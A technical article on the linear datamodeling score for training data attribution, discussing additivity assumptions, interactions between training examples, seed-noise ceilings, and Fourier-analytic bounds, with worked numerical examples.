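# Additivity and hidden data interactions in the linear datamodeling score

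## What the linear datamodeling score measures

Training data attribution measures how much each part of a training set contributes to a trained model's behaviour. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists finding mislabelled examples, selecting data and compensating copyright holders among its uses. The behaviour to be explained is usually one number for one input, called the query. For a classifier, the number may be the loss on a particular test image, or the margin, which is the log-ratio of the correct label's probability to that of the best competing label. For a generative model, it is typically the log-likelihood of a given output. Most methods score single training examples, but *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also covers methods that score tokens or whole datasets.

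For a fixed query and a training set of n examples, the output function f(S) is the average of the number of interest over many runs that train the model on a subset S alone, with the rest of the training recipe unchanged. The average is needed because the initial weights and the order of the batches are random. The difference between f on the full set and f on the full set without example i is the leave-one-out effect of i, and removing several examples together gives a group effect. An attribution method tries to estimate these effects without all the retraining. For each query, it returns n attribution scores τ₁, …, τₙ, one for each training example.

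A datamodel, an idea that Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a function that predicts f(S) from the list of examples in S. The linear kind has the form

θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if example i is in S and 0 if it is not. Adding example i then changes the prediction by θᵢ whatever else is in the subset. As Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, prove, one can write every possible f exactly in this form after adding product terms such as c₁₂z₁z₂ and c₁₂₃z₁z₂z₃, and there is only one way to do so. The product terms are the interactions. If c₁₂ is not zero, the effect of example 1 depends on whether example 2 is there. Additivity is the assumption that all the product terms vanish, in which case the effect of a group equals the sum of its members' single effects.

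### From scores to a correlation

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) in *TRAK* because they saw problems with the existing ways of checking attribution scores. Looking at the top-scoring examples by eye is subjective. Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values (an example's effect averaged over many possible sets of other training examples) are good reference values but require too much computation for large models. Success at a side task, such as spotting wrong labels, may depend on features specific to that task. They instead judged a method by its counterfactual predictions, that is, by how well its scores predict what happens when the training set changes.

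1. Draw M random subsets of the training set, each with αn examples, where α is the sampling fraction.
2. Train the model R times on each subset with different random seeds, and average the outputs on the query to estimate f(S).
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by summed score and again by retrained output, and take the Spearman correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.
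5. Do the same for every query and average.

Retraining the M·R models takes most of the computation, but the same models can be used for every query and every attribution method being compared. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets and up to 2,000 queries, and *Daunce* (2025) used 2,000 subsets at α = 0.5. According to the *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)* page of quanda, a software library for evaluating attribution methods, the LDS is the library's most computationally demanding benchmark, and its published configurations use 100 subset models.

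Suppose a method gives four training examples the scores 4, 2, 1 and 0, and α = 0.5, so there are six possible subsets of size two. Suppose also that the true output equals the sum of the scores in the subset, except when the subset contains both examples 1 and 2, which overlap in content. The output is then 1.5 less than the sum. In the notation above, f(S) = 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ − 1.5z₁z₂.

| Subset | Summed score | Retrained output | Rank by sum | Rank by output |
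|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 6 | 4.5 | 1 | 2 |
| {1, 3} | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| {1, 4} | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| {2, 3} | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| {2, 4} | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| {3, 4} | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Without ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6D/(M(M² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared rank differences. Here D = 2 and M = 6, so the LDS for this query is 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94. The overlap makes the output of {1, 2} a quarter lower than predicted, which swaps two neighbouring subsets in the ranking. An interaction lowers the LDS only to the extent that it reorders the sampled subsets. If the shortfall had been 0.9 instead of 1.5, no ranks would have changed and the LDS would have been 1. If examples 1 and 2 had cancelled each other entirely, leaving an output of 0, their subset would have dropped from first place to last and the LDS would have fallen to 0.14.

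Measurement noise also lowers the LDS. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) calculates the size of this effect for the version of the LDS that uses Pearson correlation, which compares raw values instead of ranks. When results are averaged over R random seeds per subset, the measured correlation is ρ/√(1 + λ/R), where ρ is the true correlation and λ is the variance from random seeds divided by the variance of f(S) across subsets. The paper's median estimate of λ was 3.43 for a small image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, against 0.19 and 0.39 in two language settings. With λ at 3.43 and five seeds per subset, a common choice, the measured correlation would be about 0.77 even if the predictions were perfect. Drawing more subsets does not raise this ceiling, but averaging over more seeds does. Vary and colleagues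 also derive a correction for it from the spread between seeds. An LDS well below 1 therefore does not by itself show that training examples interact.

### Where additivity enters

Step 3 of the procedure is the additive step. Predicting an outcome for a subset from a list of n scores requires a rule for combining them. Park and colleagues chose the sum because, they observed, "the vast majority of data attribution methods are *additive*", meaning that they define the importance of a group as the total importance of its members.

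Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics that many attribution methods build on, show how a method can be additive without anyone having decided that it should be. Give every training example a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss Lᵢ. Training on the full set means that all the weights are 1; training on S means weight 1 for the members of S and weight 0 for the rest. The trained parameters θ are now a function of the weights, and so is the output f. If the loss is strictly convex and training has reached its minimum, the weighted gradients cancel:

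w₁∇L₁(θ) + … + wₙ∇Lₙ(θ) = 0.

Differentiate this condition with respect to wᵢ, at the point where all the weights are 1. That gives ∂θ/∂wᵢ = −H⁻¹∇Lᵢ(θ), where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. By the chain rule the output responds at the rate

τᵢ = ∂f/∂wᵢ = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ(θ).

In their survey, Deng and colleagues give the same derivation for removing an example, which flips the sign, and they use the average loss instead of the total, which introduces a factor of 1/n.

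So far this is only a slope at one point. To say anything about a subset one has to follow the slope from all weights at 1 to the weights that stand for S. A first-order Taylor expansion does that:

f(S) ≈ f(full set) − (sum of τᵢ over the examples left out of S).

Every example is either left out or kept, so the right-hand side is also a constant plus the sum of τᵢ over the members of S, which is a linear datamodel. The first-order approximation drops the next terms in the expansion, which have the form ½(wᵢ − 1)(wⱼ − 1) ∂²f/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ. For i ≠ j, these terms are the first that can capture a dependence between two examples, so Park and colleagues call the approximation equivalent to an additivity assumption. The approximation also extrapolates a long way, because the derivative describes an infinitesimal change of weight, while at α = 0.5 half of the weights go to zero.

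Park and colleagues count Shapley values as additive by axiom, which seems loose. The classical additivity axiom for Shapley values is about adding two output functions over the same data. The values must add up to a fixed total only for the full training set, where they sum to the difference in output between training on everything and training on nothing. For smaller subsets, the sum may be a poor prediction of the output. Heidari and colleagues give an example with four groups of training data, where the output is 1 if the subset contains at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, every group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the sum for any two groups is 1/2, although the output is 1 for four of the six pairs and 0 for the other two. Because the prediction is the same for every pair, it cannot rank them, and the LDS over these pairs is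 undefined even though the Shapley values are exactly right.

Any other choice of four scores would also give a correlation of zero, or an undefined one. The two failing pairs, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, are complements, so their summed scores average half of the grand total. The four successful pairs also form two sets of complements, so their summed scores have the same average. The same symmetry holds for the ranks, so the failing and successful pairs also have the same average rank, which makes the correlation zero. When a dataset contains both redundant groups and jointly necessary groups, as this one does, there may be no additive scores that correlate with the outcomes.

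### What the ranking cannot test

The standard LDS uses Spearman correlation, which depends only on order, and subsets that are all the same size. Each choice makes the score insensitive to something a user might care about.

Multiplying every attribution score by the same positive number multiplies every sum by that number and leaves the ranks unchanged, so a method could overstate all effects a thousandfold without lowering its LDS. Adding a constant c to every score also preserves the ranks, because each subset has αn members and every sum shifts by αn·c. In the worked example, subtracting 5 from each score turns 4, 2, 1 and 0 into −1, −3, −4 and −5, and the LDS is still 0.94. But under the original scores, removing example 1 is predicted to lower the output by 4, while under the new scores it is predicted to raise the output by 1. With subsets of a fixed size, the LDS therefore tests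 comparisons between examples, not whether an example helps or harms, because changing one subset into another always means swapping some members for others.

The offset matters again if each example enters a subset independently with probability p, because subset sizes then vary and adding a constant to every score shifts the predictions for larger subsets by more. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive factor still doesn't change the correlation. Pearson correlation would not fix either problem, since it too is unchanged by shifting or rescaling all the predictions.

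Because the LDS uses ranks, it is also unchanged by any strictly increasing transformation of the output, which is not true of a Pearson correlation. Suppose the output in the four-example case were 2 raised to the power of the summed score, so that the six subsets gave 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2. The LDS would be exactly 1, even though replacing example 4 with example 1 would add 60 to the output when the subset also contains example 2 and only 30 when it contains example 3, which is an interaction by the definition above. Taking logarithms of the output removes the interaction. Whether training data interact can thus depend on the scale used to measure the output, and a rank correlation is the same on all such scales. This may not matter much in practice for random subsets. Vary and colleagues compared the Spearman and Pearson versions in 220 settings and found differences of at most about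 0.02, because predictions and outputs were close to jointly Gaussian.

Heidari and colleagues therefore use the error in predicted values to judge forecasts of what happens when data are removed, and regard the LDS as a complement. That seems right for any use in which the size of the effect matters, such as deciding whether deleting a group of documents would change a model's answer or only slightly shift its probability.

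### Additive scores and additive models

Additivity can refer to two different claims. The first is that attribution methods are additive, because they give each example a fixed score and people add the scores up. This is true by construction. Heidari and colleagues prove the formal version, that any predictor built by summing fixed scores has no interaction terms and gives each example the same marginal effect in every context. The second is that the trained model is approximately additive, meaning that f itself has negligible interaction terms. This is an empirical claim, and whether it holds can depend on the model, the query and the kind of subset.

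Park and colleagues' observation that most methods are additive is about the methods themselves. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) apply the claim to models in *Bergson*, a software library for attribution, whose methods approximate leave-one-out effects and assume that removing a set of examples has roughly the summed leave-one-out effects of its members. In their survey, Deng and colleagues warn that such an assumption lacks theoretical justification for many popular methods, including influence functions and Shapley values.

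The LDS tests both at once. A linear datamodel can be fitted by regressing the retrained outputs on the inclusion indicators z₁, …, zₙ. Park and colleagues treat such a fit as a kind of oracle, available only to those who can train tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. The regression returns weights whether or not f is additive. If f is not additive, the weights give the best linear approximation to it over the sampled subsets. With Pearson correlation, no attribution method that sums fixed scores can beat the best linear fit over the same population of subsets. A low LDS may therefore mean that the scores are far from the best weights, that f is far from linear over such subsets, or that there were too few seeds.

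A high LDS is also easy to over-read. According to *FrED* (2026), a high correlation indicates that the scores "correctly capture the marginal contribution of each training sample". But in the worked example, example 2 has no single marginal contribution, because it adds 2 to the output if example 1 is absent and 0.5 if it is present. The scores 4, 2, 1 and 0, which describe each example's effect on its own, rank example 2 above example 3. The exact leave-one-out effects from the full set are 2.5, 0.5, 1 and 0, which rank example 3 above example 2. Both sets of scores have an LDS of 0.94, because each, when summed, puts two neighbouring subsets among the six in the wrong order. For the leave-one-out effects, those subsets are {2, 4} and {3, 4}.

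## What retraining on random subsets shows

The strongest evidence that trained models are roughly additive comes from *Datamodels*, in which Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained almost four million image classifiers on random subsets of two datasets. The datasets were CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a collection of satellite images, of which they used 21,404 for training. They wanted to know whether a linear datamodel could predict a classifier's margin on a given image using only the list of examples the classifier was trained on.

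| Classifiers trained on | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 million | 750,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| FMoW | none | 375,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 |

Estimating an image's effect requires many models trained with it and many trained without it, and the smaller group limits the precision. With the numbers in the table, that group is about the same size at every α. Each CIFAR-10 image appears in about 150,000 subsets at α = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and is missing from about 150,000 at α = 0.75.

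Ilyas and colleagues then fitted a linear datamodel for every test image using the lasso, a form of regression that minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, in line with their expectation that a prediction does not depend on every training example. A datamodel fitted to 300,000 models without the penalty predicted outputs for new subsets less accurately than one fitted to 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty. They chose the margin as the output because recording only whether the classifier was right would discard its confidence, and because least-squares regression handles yes-or-no outcomes badly.

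To test the fits, they drew new subsets, trained 100 classifiers on each and averaged the margins for each subset. These averages had a Pearson correlation above 0.99 with the predicted margins. Adding up fixed weights was apparently enough to predict the average result of hundreds of steps of non-convex optimisation.

That correlation pools all the test images, whereas an LDS is computed separately for each query. Pooling can inflate the correlation because some images are easy for almost any classifier and others are hard. If the variance of the margin between images were 50 times its variance between subsets for a single image, a predictor that always gave each image its own average margin would also reach 0.99, without containing any information about the effect of training data. Ilyas and colleagues do show three individual images for which the relationship is strongly linear. They also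 compare the datamodels' squared error with a noise floor, which is the error that random seeds would cause even if the average output were predicted perfectly. Any error above that floor comes from imprecise weights or from interactions.

### Scores for cheaper methods

Park and colleagues developed TRAK to get similar predictions from far fewer models. TRAK replaces the trained network with a linear approximation around its final parameters, shrinks the gradients with a random projection, and applies a formula for leave-one-out effects in logistic regression. It then averages the results over several networks, each trained on a random half of the data. The evaluation used 100 subsets at α = 0.5, five models per subset and 2,000 queries. The table gives the LDS of TRAK and three alternatives, with the number of trained models used to compute each set of scores in brackets. One alternative,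 TracIn, adds up the similarity between a training example's gradients and the query's at several points during training.

| Task | TRAK | Influence functions | TracIn | Linear datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 | 0.203 (5) | – | 0.056 (100) | 0.162 (1,000) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.037 (1) | 0.056 (20) | 0.199 (5,000) |
| QNLI (question answering) | 0.416 (10) | 0.114 (1) | 0.077 (1) | 0.344 (20,000) |
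| ImageNet (1,000 image classes) | 0.188 (100) | 0.037 (20) | 0.008 (1) | 0.145 (30,000) |

The last column contains the same kind of linear fit that reached 0.99 in the earlier experiment, yet its LDS on CIFAR-10 is only 0.199. The two results are compatible because the experiments differ in ways unrelated to interactions. Here the fit estimated 50,000 weights from 5,000 models, whereas Ilyas and colleagues used 300,000 models at the same sampling fraction. The reference outputs were averaged over five seeds instead of 100, and the correlation was computed within each test image. Park and colleagues note that datamodels can overtake TRAK with enough computation.

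Some of their choices made the outputs easier for an additive method to predict. They measured the log-odds of the correct label, which earlier work had found to be close to linear in the training examples. They warn that a less linear output would limit every method that sums scores. For QNLI, they also removed a saturating function just before the model's last layer, which raised the LDS. Their results are therefore for outputs and models that they had adapted somewhat to the test.

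Most later work has kept the half-size subsets. *LoRIF* (2026), which compresses the stored gradients, used 100 subsets. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) also used 100, or 64 for image-generating diffusion models, with 500 generated images as queries. *Daunce* averaged over 10,000 queries. Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on 400 random halves of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and used 481 documents as queries. They obtained an LDS of 0.464 with EK-FAC, an influence-function method that approximates the Hessian, when they averaged its scores over ten models and the outputs over five seeds.

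### The ceiling set by random seeds

The noise formula of Vary and colleagues helps estimate how much of the gap between such scores and 1 is noise. It gives perfect predictions a ceiling of 1/√(1 + λ/R), where λ is again the ratio of seed variance to subset variance. Their median estimates for half-size subsets give the following ceilings.

| Seeds per subset | CIFAR-10 (λ = 3.43) | QNLI (λ = 0.19) | WikiText-2 (λ = 0.39) |
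|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Averaging R independent runs helps because it divides the seed variance by R without changing the effect of the subset. The language models need less averaging, perhaps because they all start from one pretrained checkpoint, while the CIFAR-10 networks start from random weights.

Dividing a measured LDS by its ceiling estimates what the score would be without seed noise. For TRAK on CIFAR-10, where the ceiling is 0.77, the score rises from 0.271 to about 0.35. On QNLI it rises to about 0.42, barely above the measured score. For EK-FAC on WikiText-2, it rises from 0.464 to about 0.48. These estimates are approximate because the formula is for Pearson correlation and λ differs between queries, but they suggest that seed noise explains only a small part of the shortfall from a perfect score of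 1.

With a fixed budget of training runs, using more seeds per subset means using fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues avoid this trade-off by estimating the seed variance from the differences between models trained on the same subset, then subtracting 1/R of it from the variance of the averaged outputs. On CIFAR-10, this correction with two seeds left much less bias than plain averaging over 20. Earlier work relied on averaging alone. The experiments that introduced SOURCE, a method that follows the training run in segments and does not assume convergence, used 5 to 100 seeds per subset, depending on the task, because the scores of TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE improved with more seeds.

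Attribution scores are also noisy because they depend on which trained model the method starts from. Averaging the scores over E models reduces this noise in the same way, and Vary and colleagues predicted the LDS of larger ensembles from two members, usually to within 0.008. Their third source of error, the limited number of subsets, is minor with the usual 100. If the true LDS is 0.5 and the predictions and outputs are jointly Gaussian, the expected estimate is too low by about 0.09 with four subsets but by less than 0.005 with 100.

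### Removing one per cent and removing half

Seed noise disappears if every retraining uses the same initial weights and the same order of data. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call this setting single-model attribution, which aims to predict how one specific training run would have turned out with different data, rather than the average over many runs. Their method applies the chain rule backwards through every training step to compute the exact derivative of the output with respect to each training example's weight, whereas earlier influence-function methods for neural networks approximated it. Each query takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model, so they tested only 50 CIFAR-10 images, 50 passages for GPT-2 and 32 exam questions for Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters.

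With a random 1% of the training data removed (α = 0.99), MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, against about 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B it had 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions also matched the actual losses in absolute size, which the LDS does not measure. Its LDS fell as the share of removed data rose to 20%, but stayed well above that of the existing methods.

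The high scores at 1% are good evidence that f is nearly additive close to the full training set, at least for these runs. The comparison with other methods is harder to interpret, because TRAK estimates an average over seeds but was judged here on a single run. The training recipes are also a selected group. MAGIC requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly, and Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard recipes are not smooth. They could use adapted versions, but additive predictions are also more likely to work for a recipe chosen to have stable derivatives.

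The share of removed data matters in the earlier example, f(S) = 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ − 1.5z₁z₂. Suppose each example enters the subset independently with probability p. The average effect of example 2 is then 2 − 1.5p. At p = 0.99 this is about 0.52, close to its leave-one-out effect from the full set, but at p = 0.5 it is 1.25. So the best weights for predicting random halves differ from the best weights for predicting small removals. Even the best linear fit misses some of the output's variance, 0.3% at p = 0.99 and 4% at p = 0.5. The interaction is equally strong in both cases, but it adds little to the error when nearly all the subsets contain both examples.

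This makes the decline of MAGIC's score at larger removals hard to interpret. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute it to curvature and consider the method in some sense optimal among linear predictors. That seems right for small removals. But when 20% of the data is removed, weights fitted to subsets of that kind might predict better than derivatives taken at the full set, so the decline reflects both a shift in the average effects and variation that no linear datamodel can capture.

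TRAK trains each network on a different random half of the data, which suits the standard test better. Park and colleagues point out that, over random subsets, the difference between the average output with and without an example is approximately the example's average leave-one-out effect within those subsets. TRAK therefore estimates something close to the average effect that matters at α = 0.5. Park and colleagues introduced this step partly to handle duplicated examples, because removing one copy from the full training set can have almost no effect.

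Few papers vary the sampling fraction. Park and colleagues compared TRAK's scores at α = 0.5 and 0.75 on the cats-and-dogs task and found that the LDS values of individual queries were highly correlated between the two fractions. The values were lower than in their main results, but they trained only one model per subset for this comparison, which added noise. The result suggests that queries that are easy to predict at one fraction are also easy at the other, but it is weaker evidence on whether additivity holds equally well at both.

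Larger subsets reduce the effect of interactions but increase the effect of noise. If f is additive and examples enter independently, the variance of the output across subsets is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared weights, which is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. If the weights and seed variance stayed the same, λ for CIFAR-10 would rise from 3.43 to about 87, and the ceiling with five seeds would drop from 0.77 to about 0.23. In the SOURCE experiments, the LDS did fall sharply when each subset left out only one example. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), a study of curvature approximations in influence functions, describes the choice of α as a compromise in which small subsets give too little signal and large ones take nearly as much compute as full retraining. By the variance calculation above, very large subsets also give too little signal, unless the seeds are fixed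 as in MAGIC.

### Telling the causes apart

Seed noise is the easiest cause of a low LDS to isolate, because models trained repeatedly on the same subset differ only in their seeds. Comparing several methods on the same retrained models reveals poor attribution scores. On CIFAR-10, TRAK had an LDS of 0.271 and influence functions had 0.037. Both were compared against the same kind of reference outputs, with the same noise and interactions, so the difference must come from the attribution scores.

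The comparison also sets a minimum for how additive the model is. A squared Pearson correlation is the share of variance that a linear function of the summed scores explains. If TRAK's noise-free correlation on CIFAR-10 is about 0.35, additive effects account for at least 12% of the variance across random halves. A low LDS doesn't set an upper limit on additivity, because better scores might explain much of the remaining variance.

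One could measure interactions directly by fitting a linear datamodel to so many retrained models that its weights are almost exact, testing it on new subsets separately for each query, and correcting for seed noise. Any remaining prediction error would be due to interactions. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues comes closest to this, but their main correlation pools the test images. They have released the fitted weights and the predictions of all four million classifiers, so others could do the calculation for individual images.

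A linear fit takes much less compute when there are few units to remove. *Tensor Network Datamodels* reports two experiments that treated whole groups of training data as the units, one with eight groups and 128 observed outcomes and the other with twelve groups and 160 outcomes. Linear predictions had an LDS of about 0.34 in one of the two experiments and 0.03 in the other. So few weights should be reasonably easy to estimate from that many outcomes, so interactions are a more likely explanation for these scores than for TRAK's low scores on CIFAR-10.

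Removing whole groups is also a different test from removing individual examples. Suppose a prediction depends on a cluster of 20 similar photographs, any one of which would be enough. If the cluster is one of eight groups, half of all random selections of four groups leave it out. If the photographs are sampled individually from a large training set, about 96% of random halves contain between 6 and 14 of them, and removing a random 1% of the set leaves all 20 in place about four times out of five. Subsets with none of the 20 are so rare that a set of 100 subsets, or even the 2,000 in *Daunce*, will almost certainly not include one. A linear datamodel could therefore predict every sampled subset well and still be badly wrong about the effect of removing the whole cluster.

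## Fourier analysis of how outputs depend on the training set

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, used Fourier analysis to quantify this gap between random subsets and chosen groups exactly. They split the output function f into the part that a linear datamodel can represent and the part it cannot, and derived a formula for the error on a chosen group. They assume that each example enters the subset independently with probability p, but make no assumptions about the network or the training algorithm.

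### Splitting the output into orders

Describe a subset by n numbers x₁, …, xₙ, where xᵢ is +1 if example i is in the subset and −1 if it is not. The mean of xᵢ is μ = 2p − 1 and its variance is σ² = 4p(1 − p), so the rescaled variable

φᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/σ

has mean 0 and variance 1. At p = 1/2 it is just xᵢ. At p = 0.9 it is 1/3 when the example is present and −3 when it is absent.

For any set T of examples, let φ_T be the product of the φᵢ over the members of T, with φ_∅ = 1 for the empty set. Now take two sets T and U and average φ_T·φ_U over random subsets. Because examples enter independently, the average is a product of separate averages. An example in only one of the two sets contributes a factor of 0, and an example in both contributes the average of φᵢ², which is 1. The result is therefore 1 if T and U are the same set and 0 otherwise. Functions with this property form an orthonormal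 basis, the analogue of perpendicular axes of unit length, and one can write every f as

f = sum over all T of f̂_T·φ_T, where f̂_T is the average of f·φ_T.

The numbers f̂_T are the Fourier coefficients of f. A coefficient reflects an interaction only if T has at least two members, although *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms "Fourier coefficient" and "interaction" interchangeably.

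Let B_k be the sum of the squared coefficients of all sets of size k. When we square the expansion and average, the cross terms vanish, so the average of f² is B₀ + B₁ + B₂ + … (Parseval's identity). B₀ is the squared mean of f, so the variance of f is the sum of the remaining terms, B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + ….

One can also write f exactly as a weighted sum of products of inclusion indicators, with terms such as c·z₁z₂. Unlike c, the Fourier coefficients depend on p. In the Fourier basis, c·z₁z₂ has a coefficient of c·p(1 − p) for the pair {1, 2}, and the rest goes into the constant and the two single-example terms. Part of every interaction therefore counts as additive, and a linear datamodel can capture that part.

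### The best linear datamodel

Each inclusion indicator zᵢ is a constant plus a multiple of φᵢ, so every linear datamodel has the form c₀ + c₁φ₁ + … + cₙφₙ. Subtract it from f, square the difference and average. The cross terms vanish again, which leaves

mean squared error = (f̂_∅ − c₀)² + sum over i of (f̂ᵢ − cᵢ)² + B₂ + B₃ + ….

Only the first two parts depend on the choice of datamodel, and both are zero when cᵢ = f̂ᵢ and c₀ = f̂_∅. The best linear datamodel therefore keeps the constant and first-order terms, and its error is B₂ + B₃ + ⋯. In terms of weights on the zᵢ, the solution is θᵢ = 2f̂ᵢ/σ. Saunshi and colleagues show that this weight is also the average change in f from adding example i, taken over random subsets of the other examples. This average is well defined even if the effect of adding the example varies widely between subsets.

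They also solve the problem with a penalty of strength λ on the weights. The lasso, which Ilyas and colleagues used, moves every f̂ᵢ towards zero by λ/σ and sets those smaller than λ/σ in magnitude to zero. A penalty on the squared weights multiplies every weight by the same factor, 1/(1 + 4λ/σ²). With exact outputs for all subsets, the squared penalty would therefore leave the LDS unchanged, but the lasso could change the ranking.

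Majority-of-three is a small function with strong interactions. Suppose the output is +1 if at least two of three particular examples are in the subset and −1 otherwise. At p = 1/2,

f = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The three first-order coefficients are each ½, so B₁ = 3/4. The triple product gives B₃ = 1/4, and B₀ and B₂ are zero, so the linear part explains 75% of the variance.

| Examples present | Output | Best linear prediction |
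|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −1 | −1.5 |

Each example's effect here depends on which others are present. Adding example 1 raises the output by 2 if exactly one of the others is present and does nothing otherwise. Its datamodel weight is 1, the average of these two effects, even though removing any one example from the full set doesn't change the output.

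### A ceiling on the correlation

The LDS is a correlation, not a squared error. A limit on the correlation follows from the same decomposition, although Saunshi and colleagues do not derive it. Let g be any additive predictor, with first-order coefficients g₁, …, gₙ and no others. The covariance of f and g is the sum of the products f̂ᵢgᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √B₁ times the standard deviation of g. Dividing by both standard deviations gives

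correlation(f, g) ≤ √(B₁/(B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + …)).

The best linear weights reach this ceiling, as does any positive multiple of them. The ceiling is √0.75, or about 0.87, for majority-of-three and about 0.98 for the earlier four-example function, in which B₂ is 4% of the variance at p = 1/2. Seed noise lowers the measured correlation further. The noise ceiling for CIFAR-10 is 0.77 at five seeds per subset, so the highest possible measured correlation for a majority-type output would be about 0.67.

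The inequality does not apply directly to the standard LDS, which uses ranks and subsets of a fixed size. Using ranks can raise the score above the ceiling, as in the earlier example where the output is 2 to the power of the summed score. The LDS there is 1, but at p = 1/2 the Pearson correlation with any additive predictor is at most 0.86. The gap is probably small for real models, since Vary and colleagues found that the rank and Pearson correlations nearly agree.

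Fixing the subset size can matter more. Including one example then slightly lowers the chance of including another, so the φ_T are no longer exactly orthogonal. It also removes all variation in the number of examples, which an additive predictor might have captured. In the earlier case of four data groups, no additive predictor had a correlation above zero over subsets of exactly two groups, but when each group is included independently with probability 1/2, B₁ is 4/7 of the variance and the ceiling on the correlation is 0.76. With thousands of examples, the dependence between any two of them is negligible, but the variation due to subset size is still missing.

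### Noise stability

None of this explains why B₂ + B₃ + … should be small for a neural network. Saunshi and colleagues offer an intuitive reason based on noise stability, which measures how similar the outputs are for two overlapping training sets. The first set is a random subset x. The second, x′, is built one example at a time: with probability ρ, the example is included exactly when it is in x, and otherwise it is included with probability p, independently of x. The two subsets are identical at ρ = 1 and independent at ρ = 0. At p = 1/2 and ρ = 0.1, x′ contains on average 55% of the examples in x.

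The noise stability h(ρ) is the average of f(x)·f(x′). For a single example, the average of φᵢ(x)·φᵢ(x′) is ρ, so a set of k examples contributes a factor of ρᵏ, and

h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + B₃ρ³ + ….

Higher-order interactions fade faster as the overlap shrinks. One can also construct x and x′ by drawing their common part and then adding two separate random sets of examples. With enough training data, Saunshi and colleagues argue, the two resulting models should behave similarly on a test image, so h(ρ) should be close to its maximum, h(1). They then use a standard result from Fourier analysis:

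(B₂ + B₃ + …)/(B₀ + B₁ + B₂ + …) ≤ (1 − h(ρ)/h(1))/(1 − ρ²).

The proof replaces ρ with 1 in the first-order term and every higher power of ρ with ρ². Neither change can decrease h(ρ), and the proof then rearranges the resulting inequality.

This makes the bound loose when the mean of f is near zero. For majority-of-three, the bound is at least 75% for every ρ, although the true value is 25%. At small ρ, h(ρ) is almost entirely B₀, so high stability mainly indicates that the output's mean is large compared with its variation. Saunshi and colleagues note that a constant counts as a linear function, but a constant has no correlation with anything, so high noise stability alone is weak evidence that the LDS can be high.

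### Estimating the error without fitting a datamodel

Measuring h at several values of ρ gives a better estimate of B₂ + B₃ + …, because h is a polynomial in ρ whose coefficients include B₂, B₃, and so on. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Estimate h(0), h(ρ) and h(2ρ) for some small ρ by training models on pairs of overlapping subsets and averaging the products of their outputs. Estimate h(1) from the average squared output.
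2. Fit a quadratic with non-negative coefficients to the values at 0, ρ and 2ρ. Its constant and linear coefficients estimate B₀ and B₁.
3. Subtract both from h(1).

For majority-of-three with ρ = 0.1, the exact stabilities are h(0) = 0, h(0.1) = 0.07525 and h(0.2) = 0.152. The quadratic through these points has a linear coefficient of 0.745, and since h(1) = 1, the estimated error is 1 − 0.745 = 0.255. The true value is 0.25, and the estimate differs slightly because the quadratic has no cubic term.

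Measuring h accurately enough is hard. Because the fit has to recover a slope from nearby points, an error of 0.01 in h(0.1) would change the estimate of B₁ by 0.2. A larger ρ reduces this problem but increases the contribution of higher-order terms. By balancing these two effects, Saunshi and colleagues prove that for outputs within a fixed range, about 1/ε³ trained models are enough to estimate the datamodel's error to within ε with high probability, regardless of n. Fitting the datamodel itself can take on the order of n/ε² models, or fewer if most weights are zero.

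They tested the method on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They trained networks on random halves of a set of 10,000 training images and used the margin as the output. For each of ρ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, they drew 600 pairs of subsets and trained ten networks per subset, for a total of 12,000 networks per value. The networks averaged about 71% accuracy. They found that including the point ρ = 1 in the polynomial fit made the estimates more robust in practice, although their proof does not cover this version.

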